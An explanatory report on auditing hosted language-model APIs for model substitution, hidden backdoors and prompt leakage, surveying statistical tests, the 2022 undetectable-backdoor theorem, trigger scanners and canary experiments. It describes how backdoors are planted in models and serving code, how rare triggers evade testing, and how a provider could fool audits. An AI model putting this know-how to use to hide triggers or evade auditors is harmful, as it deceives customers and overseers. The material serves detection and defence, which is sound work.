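Gao and colleagues' test sends each prompt about ten times, and a provider watching for audits could notice the repetition. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt once and takes its prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, so that an audit looks like ordinary traffic. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026.

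For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the service and 100 from a private copy of the model. The auditor then uses the copy to score how predictable each of the 101 answers is. At every position in an answer, the copy ranks the possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the auditor records the rank of the actual token. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer made up entirely of the copy's top-ranked tokens scores zero.

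The auditor then finds where the service's answer falls among the 100 others. If both models are the same, it is equally likely to fall anywhere, just as one more runner from the same club is equally likely to finish in any position. Over many prompts, the positions r (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) should spread evenly. If another model is answering, they tend to bunch up. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness of n positions, sorted from smallest to largest:

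ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]².

The auditor rejects the service's claim if ω² is larger than chance would produce 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests using the same number of requests to the service. They varied the substituted share from zero to 100% and averaged the power over that range. A useless test would score about 0.05, which is the false alarm rate.

| Substitute for the full-precision model | Rank-based test | MMD test |
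|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test did better on 4-bit copies, though only barely on Llama. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral. Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules were much easier to detect, and the rank-based test averaged at least 0.858 in all six cases. An attacker who makes a model misbehave on ordinary requests is therefore easier to detect than a provider who uses a 4-bit or 8-bit copy to save memory.

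Zhu and colleagues did not try the test against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider might use the genuine model to answer any prompt likely to produce an unusual score. The auditor also needs the model's weights, so the test cannot directly check closed models such as GPT or Claude.

### Honest providers with different settings

Both tests assume that the auditor knows how an honest service would be set up. But providers choose their own sampling temperature (which controls how random the choice of token is), penalise repeated words or add their own instructions, and often don't document it. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, argues that an auditor has to compare a service with a range of legitimate set-ups. The company had earlier found that one developer served its own model with a penalty on repeated words, so an audit that didn't allow for such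 penalties would have wrongly reported that the model had been substituted.

Allowing for this range makes small substitutions harder to catch. The auditor has to set the threshold high enough for even the most unusual honest set-up to pass, so a dishonest provider can substitute some answers without exceeding it. *API-TAIL* calibrated both earlier tests in this way and tried them with 200 requests to a service that was substituting 10% of its answers. Both had zero power to detect the substitution. The company wrote the adapted versions of its competitors' tests and ran this comparison only on answers of up to 30 tokens. An independent trial might find more power, but the higher threshold would still make small substitutions harder to detect.

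*API-TAIL*'s own method relies on a difference between settings and substitution. A change of settings shifts all the answers a little, whereas a part-time substitute adds a few very odd ones. The auditor runs the promised model privately and measures the surprisal of each token, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. An answer's score is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²,

where sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t, Hₜ is the surprisal the model would expect there and σₜ² is its variance. A score of 3 means that the answer is three standard deviations more surprising than the model's own answers usually are. The auditor adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores balance around zero, which absorbs most of the shift from settings, and counts the answers that still score above 3. The threshold for that count comes from running the promised model under 16 to 19 legitimate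 set-ups.

With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the method's power ranged from 0.33 to 1.00 for the main substitutes in four trials, and it was higher when answers were longer. In one trial, the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The method caught the substitution 69% of the time when the old release came from one provider, but never when it came from the developer's own platform. Doubling the number of requests raised the detection rate to 93% for the provider's version and left it at zero for the developer's. An auditor who had tested only the provider's version would have trusted the method far too much.

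Each service that *API-TAIL* classed as honest set off the alarm at most 6.9% of the time. But it based this label on the providers' own statements and a short check of whether the services obeyed the temperature setting. It also excluded ten services from this group, including some that used 4-bit weights. If any of the 26 services classed as honest was secretly mixing in another model, a failure to detect it would count as a success in these results.

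People can also disagree about what counts as legitimate. *API-TAIL* includes a default system prompt (instructions the provider adds to every conversation) in its list, but a customer paying for an unmodified model could reasonably call that a breach. Statistics can't settle this, because the choice of ε belongs in the contract, and few customers have a contract that mentions it.

### Watching a service for changes

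A customer without access to a closed model's weights can still check whether the service has changed by comparing its current answers with earlier ones. Model equality testing works for this too, with last month's answers as the reference. But a change can happen on any day, so the customer has to keep testing, and a test that costs a dollar becomes expensive when it runs every hour on dozens of services.

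Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token and record the log-probabilities returned with it. Because these vary from one request to the next, the method compares their averages over repeated requests. It could detect a single step of further training, and Chauvin and colleagues put its cost at a thousandth of that of existing methods. It works only where the provider returns log-probabilities, and the provider can stop returning them.

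*One Token Is Enough* (2026) fingerprints models from the distribution of their single-token answers, without log-probabilities. When asked for a random number, a language model gives some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models, so repeating the question many times gives a cheap fingerprint. However, a provider can easily recognise short standard questions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* also cites work that trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, so a fingerprint match protects better against carelessness than against fraud.

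Tracking cannot detect a substitution made before the customer took the first sample, because later samples from the same substitute will match the first. A customer who compares each week's samples only with the previous week's may also miss a slow drift, which is a reason to keep the oldest samples. A detected change may be an upgrade that the provider announced.

A customer who buys access to a closed model through an intermediary can also compare the intermediary's answers with those from the developer's own API. This can expose a dishonest intermediary, but the customer still has to trust the developer.

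### Faults that nobody intended

Some deviations come from bugs. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model on Hugging Face's hosted service, the MMD test flagged it every time, while the rank-based test mostly passed it. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. The MMD test's kernel compares answers position by position, so it found hardly any matches. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service only 21% of the time.

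More serious faults can be harder to find, even for the provider. In September 2025 Anthropic published a postmortem of three bugs that had made its Claude models give worse answers during August and early September. The first began on 5 August and initially sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers then increased that share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. The other two bugs interfered with how the models chose tokens, and one occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

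Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. According to the postmortem, the company's quality tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made the reports look inconsistent.

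An outsider could probably have done little to detect the misrouting in the first weeks, when it affected 0.8% of requests. If the misrouted answers differed from normal ones by 0.2, the figure used in the earlier example, the overall gap would have been 0.0016, and an auditor would have needed about 390,000 answers for it to reach two standard errors. At 16% of requests, about 1,000 answers would have been enough. The 0.2 is only an assumption, and an auditor who knew to look for stray Thai characters could have found that particular bug with far fewer answers, but nobody outside had reason to look for them before they appeared.

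The harm was also uneven, which can't be seen in an average. Anthropic's routing tended to keep sending a user's follow-up requests to the same server, so one customer could get many bad answers in a row while another got none. An auditor's account might have been among those unaffected. Complaints from affected users were better evidence of a problem than any average over all traffic, although the cause could not be identified from them.

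No output test could have distinguished these bugs from deliberate cost-cutting. Anthropic stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its detailed account of the bugs makes that claim more believable, but outside customers could not verify it.

### Reference samples, causes and rare changes

Each test needs something to compare the service with, and this largely determines who can use it.

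| Test | Reference | What the service must return |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Published weights, or the service's past answers | Text, with several answers to each prompt |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Published weights on the auditor's machine | Text, with one answer to each prompt |
| *API-TAIL* | Published weights, run under many legitimate settings | Text, with one answer to each prompt |
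| IRIS | A trusted service for the same model, and samples from likely substitutes | Text of random strings |
| Log-probability tracking | The service's past log-probabilities | Log-probabilities for one token |

Running a private copy of a very large model takes hardware that most customers use a hosted service to avoid. A specialist auditor could spread that cost over many customers, but its requests would have to look like theirs and the provider would have to treat its account the same way. Otherwise, the provider could serve the correct model only to the auditor.

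A positive result means that the service's answers differ from the reference, and sometimes it also shows which known model they resemble. The same result could come from compression, a new system prompt, a software bug or an intruder who has retrained the weights. Somebody has to examine the provider's configuration and records to find the cause, and intent is even harder to establish. In practice, the customer can repeat the test on new prompts, rule out differences in settings and formatting, and take the results to the provider.

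A test that finds no difference gives the least assurance about changes that affect few prompts. If an altered model behaves differently on only one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts has about a 1% chance of including at least one that reveals the change. Collecting more answers to the same prompts doesn't improve those odds. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger far rarer than one prompt in a million.

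## Backdoors in models the customer cannot inspect

Output tests detect a substituted model from its answers to ordinary prompts, but a backdoored model can answer exactly like the clean one unless the prompt contains the trigger. The distance between S(x) and M(x), as defined earlier, can be zero for every prompt x without the trigger, in which case the customer cannot detect the backdoor by testing more of these prompts.

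Suppose the trigger occurs in a share p of the prompts a customer might test. The probability that n random tests include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ np when np is small.

If each test has a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering the backdoor, a customer who runs a million tests has about a 0.1% chance of triggering it at least once. A 95% chance would take about three billion tests, which would cost about ten million dollars at 300 answers to the dollar. The customer would still have to recognise the bad answer, which could be a program with one subtle security hole.

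Attackers can choose much rarer triggers. A common example in research is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which is five tokens long. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3.4 × 10²² possible five-token strings. A rare trigger can still harm the customer because the attacker can deliver it, perhaps inside a document that the customer's program asks the model to summarise.

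Real backdoors are often less precise than the ones in this calculation. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted the DEPLOYMENT trigger in several models and tried random parts of it. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Many ordinary prompts contain a vertical bar, so a customer could activate that backdoor by accident. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful answers. But other models in *The Trigger in the Haystack* were less sensitive to partial triggers, and an attacker could train a model further to respond only to the exact trigger.

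### The 2022 undetectability theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors would escape any feasible amount of testing. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets it change any applicant's result by altering a few digits of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and secretly sells this service to applicants.

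In the formal version, honest training produces a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. The attacker's training produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a similar input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h. *Black-box* undetectability means this holds for testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. *White-box* undetectability is stronger because it also holds for testers who have the weights.

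The black-box construction uses digital signatures:

1. The attacker creates a private signing key and a public key for checking signatures.
2. The backdoored classifier treats every input as a message m followed by a short field z, such as the unimportant last digits of several numbers.
3. It checks whether z is a valid signature of m. If it isn't, the classifier gives the original answer. If it is, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants.
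4. To use the backdoor, the attacker signs m with the private key and puts the signature in z.

Finding an input on which the two classifiers differ would require forging a signature, which no efficient tester can do if the signature scheme is secure. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse). Much of cryptography already depends on this assumption.

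Someone who reads the weights still can't find a working trigger, but may see that the model contains a signature check. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the check is easy to discover this way, and Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide it. Their white-box result needs a different construction and covers a much narrower kind of model, with one hidden layer:

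h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))).

Honest training picks the vectors gᵢ at random and then learns the weights wᵢ. The attacker picks vectors that look just as random but have a regularity along one secret direction. Adding the key to x then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which flips its sign and therefore the answer. Distinguishing these vectors from randomly chosen ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

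The attacker runs the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that the training ran correctly would not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered the source of the random numbers. However, unlike with the signature-based backdoor, anyone who sees one input before and after the attacker changes it can work out the key and use it on other inputs.

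The theorem covers classifiers with two possible answers. It does not show that ordinary language models contain such backdoors, or that anyone could hide one in their weights. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the white-box proof also needs a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, and a pre-trained model's weights have no such known distribution.

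*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a still impractical way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behavior was scrambled. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the honest models in that proof must also contain obfuscated programs. An auditor who found such a program in an ordinary commercial model would have good reason to be suspicious.

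The black-box construction matters more to an API customer, and it would probably be easier to adapt to language models, because choosing each token from a fixed list is a form of classification. Whoever controls the service could put the signature check in the serving software and leave the weights unchanged. The check wouldn't need to be well hidden, because the customer can't inspect that software.

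### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Washing your hands removes germs you can't see, and is harmless if there were none. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, apply the same idea to backdoors. They illustrate it with a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking P for x + y, the user picks a random number u and computes

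P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

The u cancels out, so the result is x + y if all three calls are correct. Since u is random, a wrong answer stored for x + y no longer matters. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common result, which makes an error much less likely.

This method requires only queries, so a customer could in principle use it on a hosted model. But it relies on the known structure of addition. The proofs for machine-learning models assume that the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The paper also shows that no such method can work without assumptions about the task. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for good contract summaries.

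Adding random noise to each input and averaging the results is less demanding, but Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to survive it. They also proved that an attacker can rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more hopeful result for language models, in which training that works on the model's internal activations improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger, though customers can't use this method unless they can change the model's weights.

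### Where a backdoor can enter

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that how well a backdoor can be hidden depends on how the attacker installs it. A backdoor learned from poisoned data is a pattern that a defender with enough suitable examples can also learn. The cryptographic guarantees of undetectability apply to attackers who modify the model directly or tamper with its random numbers, both of which are possible in a hosted system.

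An attacker may be able to poison **training data** just by publishing documents that a model company later collects from the web. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a finding by Souly and colleagues (2025) that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models grow. A larger training set therefore gives little protection. A provider may also use **downloaded weights** that already contain a backdoor, as described earlier.

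**Fine-tuning services** let customers train a hosted model further on their own examples, some of which an outsider may have poisoned. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) added 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. In 53 of 108 models, the planted text then appeared in at least 60% of answers on the target task. One model put the word "Guatemala" in most of the verses it wrote. The task itself was the trigger, so this attack falls outside the strict definition of a backdoor used here, but a customer who rarely uses the task can find it just as hard to spot.

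An attacker could also tamper with the **compiler**, which translates a model into instructions for a particular chip, or with the **serving code**. Either could be altered to change the model's answer when a trigger appears, leaving the weights file and its hash unchanged. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats tampering with code as ordinary malware and recommends malware scanning and established software security practices against it.

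Finally, an attacker may change the weights in **accelerator memory** after the server has loaded them. In a Rowhammer attack, rapidly reading some rows of memory cells can make charge leak from a neighbouring row and flip a stored bit. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first such flips on a discrete GPU, an NVIDIA A6000. They produced eight flips and showed that a single one could reduce accuracy by 56% to 80% in five image-recognition models. One flip can do this because changing the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight can multiply the weight by 65,536, turning 0.01 into about 655.

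The attack assumes that attacker and victim share the GPU's memory and that the memory's error correction is off. Lin and colleagues note that AWS and Google let customers turn it off on virtual machines. NVIDIA confirmed the problem after they reported it in January 2025. A model that suddenly fails is easy to notice, unlike a backdoor. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research that planted backdoors by flipping bits, but this would require flipping specific bits, and they produced only eight bit flips on the A6000.

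| Entry point | Who could notice | What the customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model company, if it inspects the data | Nothing |
| Downloaded weights | The provider, and anyone else who can download them | The same file, if it is public and the provider names it |
| Fine-tuning service | The provider, and whoever checks the examples | Its own examples, but not how the provider used them |
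| Compiler or serving code | The provider and its software suppliers | Published source code at most, which may not be what runs |
| Accelerator memory | The provider, through error correction or repeated checks of the loaded weights | Bad answers, if the change affects them |

On rented machines, the customer can do most of these checks itself.

### Scanning a model for hidden triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for triggers without knowing the trigger or the bad behaviour beforehand. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples used to poison them.

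1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects text fragments that recur in these outputs, much as biologists search for repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It adds each fragment x to a few ordinary prompts and computes a score.
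4. It tries the ten lowest-scoring fragments on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score is an average over prompts of

γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div,

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. L_attn is low when the model pays little attention to the fragment while processing the rest of the prompt, since models tend to process a trigger almost separately. L_ent is low when the output becomes less random, and L_div is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely.

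The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed hostile phrase, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when triggered. In the cases it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring fragments or did not make the final ten. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had planted all but two of the backdoors themselves.

None of 13 clean models set off a false alarm, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. The final step also requires someone to choose what to measure. The researchers used a text-similarity score for the fixed phrase and a security analysis tool for the insecure code, and a backdoor that did something else might need another measure.

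Backdoors without a fixed trigger phrase are harder for this approach to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment tested the scanner's premise rather than the complete scanner. Microsoft acknowledges that its method works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response.

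Other methods watch the model's internal activations while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers reading these activations recognised when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. Some needed no examples of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models of one and eight billion parameters, though its researchers knew the triggers. Such a monitor could alert a provider when a trigger arrives, even one that nobody had found beforehand.

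Customers can run a few checks themselves. Sun and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model with its base model, using only their outputs. They rank 141 candidate tasks by how much the two models' token probabilities differ, then search the fine-tuned model's answers on the top three tasks for recurring phrases that never appear in the base model's answers. The method identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack had worked well, and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the candidates, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

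A customer can also scan its own prompts for triggers before sending them. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested this defense on models that handle both text and images. A gibberish detector caught 70% of triggers made from look-alike characters, but triggers made of ordinary words passed almost every scanner.

The table below includes three further methods. BAIT searches for the attacker's phrase instead of the trigger. It relies on the assumption that a backdoored model will complete the phrase once it has the first token, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that both methods detected fewer backdoors than the Microsoft scanner, and that ICLScan had to be given the bad behaviour in advance.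 *SCOUT* (2025) describes a defence that searches training data for words with a suspiciously consistent influence on the answer.

| Method | What it needs | Available to an API customer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | No |
| Activation monitors | Internal activations | No |
| *SCOUT* | Training data | Only for data the customer supplies |
| BAIT | Token probabilities and control over how an answer begins | Only if the service offers both |
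| ICLScan | Answers, and knowledge of the bad behaviour | Yes, for a suspected behaviour |
| Sun and colleagues' method | The base model, the fine-tuned model and the probabilities of the top five tokens | Yes, if the service offers all of these |
| Prompt scanners | The customer's own prompts | Yes |

### Whether hosting makes backdoors undetectable

The case that hosting makes backdoors undetectable to customers has three premises:

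1. A customer of a managed service can only send inputs and examine what comes back.
2. An attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient tester can find in this way.
3. Somebody with control over the weights or the serving software could install it.

If all three premises are true, a customer cannot rule out a backdoor by testing. The first is true of managed services by design, and several parties fit the description in the third. The second has been proven for classifiers and is plausible for language models, but the backdoors researchers have planted through poisoned data are easier to find. Hosting matters most for these, because someone with the model files could run Microsoft's scanner and an API customer can't. Even someone with the weights couldn't find a white-box undetectable backdoor, so hosting makes no difference in that case.

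The provider can scan the model for backdoors because it has the weights and activations, and it has good reason to avoid a scandal. It may well catch a backdoor from a careless or malicious supplier. But this doesn't help if the provider or a well-placed employee planted the backdoor, and the customer could not verify the provider's report. A scan of the weights would also miss a trigger in the serving code.

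The provider could instead give an outside auditor access to the model without publishing it. The auditor then needs evidence that the copy it examined is the one that answers customers. Hardware can sign a measurement of the weights it loads, which identifies the weights but does not show that the model behaves well. An audit and a signed measurement are therefore much more useful together than separately, but the customer still has to trust the auditor's methods, which miss some backdoors.

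Anyone can audit a model with open weights, including a customer who rents a machine for a day. The result applies to the hosted service only if the provider serves the same weights. Statistical output tests can't confirm that, because a copy with an added backdoor could pass them all.

Customers may also be able to limit a backdoor's harm without finding it. A company that runs a security analysis tool on every program a model writes will catch some insecure code, whether it came from a backdoor or an ordinary mistake. This works only if the customer can check the model's answer independently. For example, a customer who asks for a summary to avoid reading a contract won't notice if the model leaves out a clause.

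## Detecting misuse of prompts and training data

A provider can summarize a contract accurately and still keep a copy of it, and no test of the model's answers can reveal this. The customer has to look for signs that someone unauthorized has the text, and those signs depend on what that person does with it.

Reading, retaining, sharing and training on prompts are separate acts. An engineer may read a prompt on a screen without saving it, and a server may keep prompts for a month without anyone reading them.

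| Act | What might reach the customer | When the customer sees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | An access log, if the provider keeps one and shares it | The reader does nothing visible with the information |
| Retaining | A visit to a link from an old prompt, or the prompt itself in a leak or a court case | The copy stays in storage |
| Passing on | An error message from another company's system, or a sign that the recipient used the text | The recipient answers normally and keeps quiet |
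| Training | A later model that can complete the customer's text | The model has learned nothing recognisable from it |

Whether a use of prompts or training data is misuse depends on the service's terms. Help Net Security's *Users lack control as major AI platforms share personal info* (2025) describes a study by the privacy company Incogni, which found that Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Pi.ai did not appear to let users opt out of training on their prompts. Such training is not misuse if the terms allow it, though it may be unwelcome. The study covered consumer services in mid-2025, and their terms may have changed since.

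### What "zero data retention" promises

Zero data retention, or ZDR, is a promise not to save prompts and answers in long-term storage. The provider still has to hold the text in memory while the model processes it, and an employee or intruder could copy it then. ZDR terms usually make exceptions for legal obligations and for investigating abuse. They also can't cover features that depend on stored data, such as saved files and conversations.

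Without such a promise, a provider may keep prompts for days, months or indefinitely. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* lists operations, training, safety, abuse monitoring and business purposes among the usual reasons for keeping them. A provider that promises not to train on prompts may still keep them for the other reasons.

A court can also force a provider to hand over prompts, but only if it has stored them. Willison (2025) quotes an objection to an order that required OpenAI to give the *New York Times* and other plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

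ZDR is weaker when a request goes through a router. The router can't inspect or erase another company's disks, so it can only choose providers that have promised ZDR, and customers who turn the setting on rely on the router's report of that promise. OpenRouter added separate ZDR settings for different providers in May 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). ConductAtlas' *Provision record* notes that OpenRouter's privacy policy does not guarantee that it can retrieve or delete data already sent to providers.

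### HD Moore's experiment

A planted secret, or canary, is information with no legitimate use, so anyone who uses it must have got hold of the text that contained it. A common kind is a working key to an AWS account that holds nothing of value. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a security researcher leaving such keys on decoy servers. An alert goes off when a thief tries a key, and the servers' records show who took it. A customer of a hosted model would get only the alert, because the theft happens on somebody else's machine.

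HD Moore, chief research officer at the security firm Dragos, used canaries to test AI services. Between July and November 2026, his team sent nearly two million requests containing made-up secrets, including web addresses, login details, AWS keys and links to private code repositories. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, each secret went to one provider in one request, so any later use could be traced to that request. The team also sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers to find out which routes leaked.

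Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* explains how researchers used error messages and image downloads to map about 2,000 routes that requests took. When one service forwards a request to another, an error from the second can appear inside an error from the first. When a service accepts a link to an image, it has to download the image, and the link's owner can see which machine requested it. Hundreds of the routes included a system that the researchers could not identify.

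The most serious finding was that intruders had apparently compromised at least three hosting providers. In the worst case, they stole a couple of hundred AWS keys, tried some of them within hours and made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. They looked for stored files and passwords, tried to activate AI models at the account owner's expense, and tried to add users so they could get back in. Under30CEO reports that none of the three providers knew about the intrusions until Dragos told them.

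UA.News reports that some of the stolen secrets came from requests that the provider had rejected before the model started. Moore concluded from this that the intruders had copied the data where it entered the provider's system. No test of the model could have revealed the copying, because the model never processed those requests.

Dragos also found that several resellers in a marketplace for AI services could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools, without breaking into anything. According to Moore, the prompts in some of these cases reached people who then used the planted credentials.

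From July to October, computers belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory visited secret addresses contained in more than half of the requests sent to its models. For requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention" (ZDR), the share was about two-thirds. The higher share doesn't show that the laboratory singled out private requests, because a privacy setting can change which providers a router uses.

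### Rival explanations for the visits

Moore later identified the laboratory as MiniMax, according to the Reuters report *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, published in The Standard. The links were typically opened from an internet connection in Singapore two or three days after the request. That delay is too long for a model with web access to have opened them while preparing an answer, which would happen within seconds or minutes. Nobody could have guessed so many unique addresses by chance.

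A leak at Dragos or in a shared router would probably have affected requests to many companies, but the visits occurred only when a request reached MiniMax's own cloud. They did not occur when other companies ran MiniMax's models on their own machines, which is strong evidence that the cause was in MiniMax's systems and not in the model.

MiniMax said its security system had collected links from messages sent through other providers and opened some of them to check for threats. It said it did not keep full conversations, had deleted the stored addresses and had stopped the practice. It found no evidence in the requests it examined that conversations had reached third parties.

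This explanation could account for the visits from Singapore, and most of them may have involved no human reader. But it also confirms that MiniMax stored part of customers' prompts. Some of those customers had asked for their prompts not to be retained, although the request may never have reached MiniMax because, as Moore put it, a privacy setting "only binds the first hop".

Other events are harder to attribute to a security scan. One secret link appeared weeks later in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. After the visits to secret links seemed to stop on 22 October, somebody tried to download private code repositories that the requests had mentioned. MiniMax's public statement addressed neither the chat nor the download attempts, according to The Standard. It is unclear who made those attempts or whether they succeeded.

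Innocent explanations are even less plausible for the AWS keys. A single call might come from a security tool testing whether an exposed key still works, but that test doesn't require adding users to the account.

It is less clear how the thieves got in. According to Cybernews, attackers had begun using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for finding security weaknesses, by November. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* describes a separate investigation in which Amazon watched AI agents search gateways for stored keys between October and mid-November. Amazon had moderate confidence that those agents also used ARTEX. Anyone can download the tool, so this is only weak evidence that the same people were involved.

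### What the companies disclosed

Several companies published their own accounts, which ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* summarises.

| Company | Its explanation | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Prompts from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
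| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service | 28 May to 11 November |

These three failures differ, but a customer could not have detected any of them from the model's answers. Novita's answers would have passed a test for model substitution, because they came from MiniMax's model on MiniMax's machines. Phala's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* advertises the model as running in a TEE, the kind of hardware-protected area used in confidential computing, but ENTER.CO's description of the disclosure does not establish whether the compromised server used one.

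Atlas Cloud, a US provider, had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore so that its customers' data would not be processed in China. It confirmed that the visits followed requests it had forwarded to MiniMax. It stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and told customers of three MiniMax models to treat any secrets they had sent as exposed.

OpenRouter found no evidence of a breach in its own systems. It removed three providers and notified customers who might have been affected. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, and adopted canary testing as a regular check. ENTER.CO names the removed providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* states that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named them. The removed providers may not be the same three where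 Dragos found intruders, since Novita described a routing error, not a break-in.

Resellers outside the well-known marketplaces may be even riskier. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service that offered Anthropic's models for 5% to 15% of the official price, partly by exploiting free credits for new accounts. Its operator could read every prompt. Some unofficial resellers collect and sell prompts, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. In an earlier test of 428 routers, which Coinlive reported in April 2026, 17 accessed AWS keys that researchers had planted.

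### How many secrets to plant

Any customer can repeat Moore's method on a smaller scale. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, recommends canaries for detecting leaks from hosted models. The number of canaries a customer needs depends on how often secrets leak and how often someone uses the leaked ones.

Let ℓ be the share of planted secrets that leak, and u the share of leaked secrets that somebody uses in a way the customer can detect. If each secret's fate is independent of the others, the chance of at least one alarm from n secrets is

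1 − (1 − ℓu)ⁿ.

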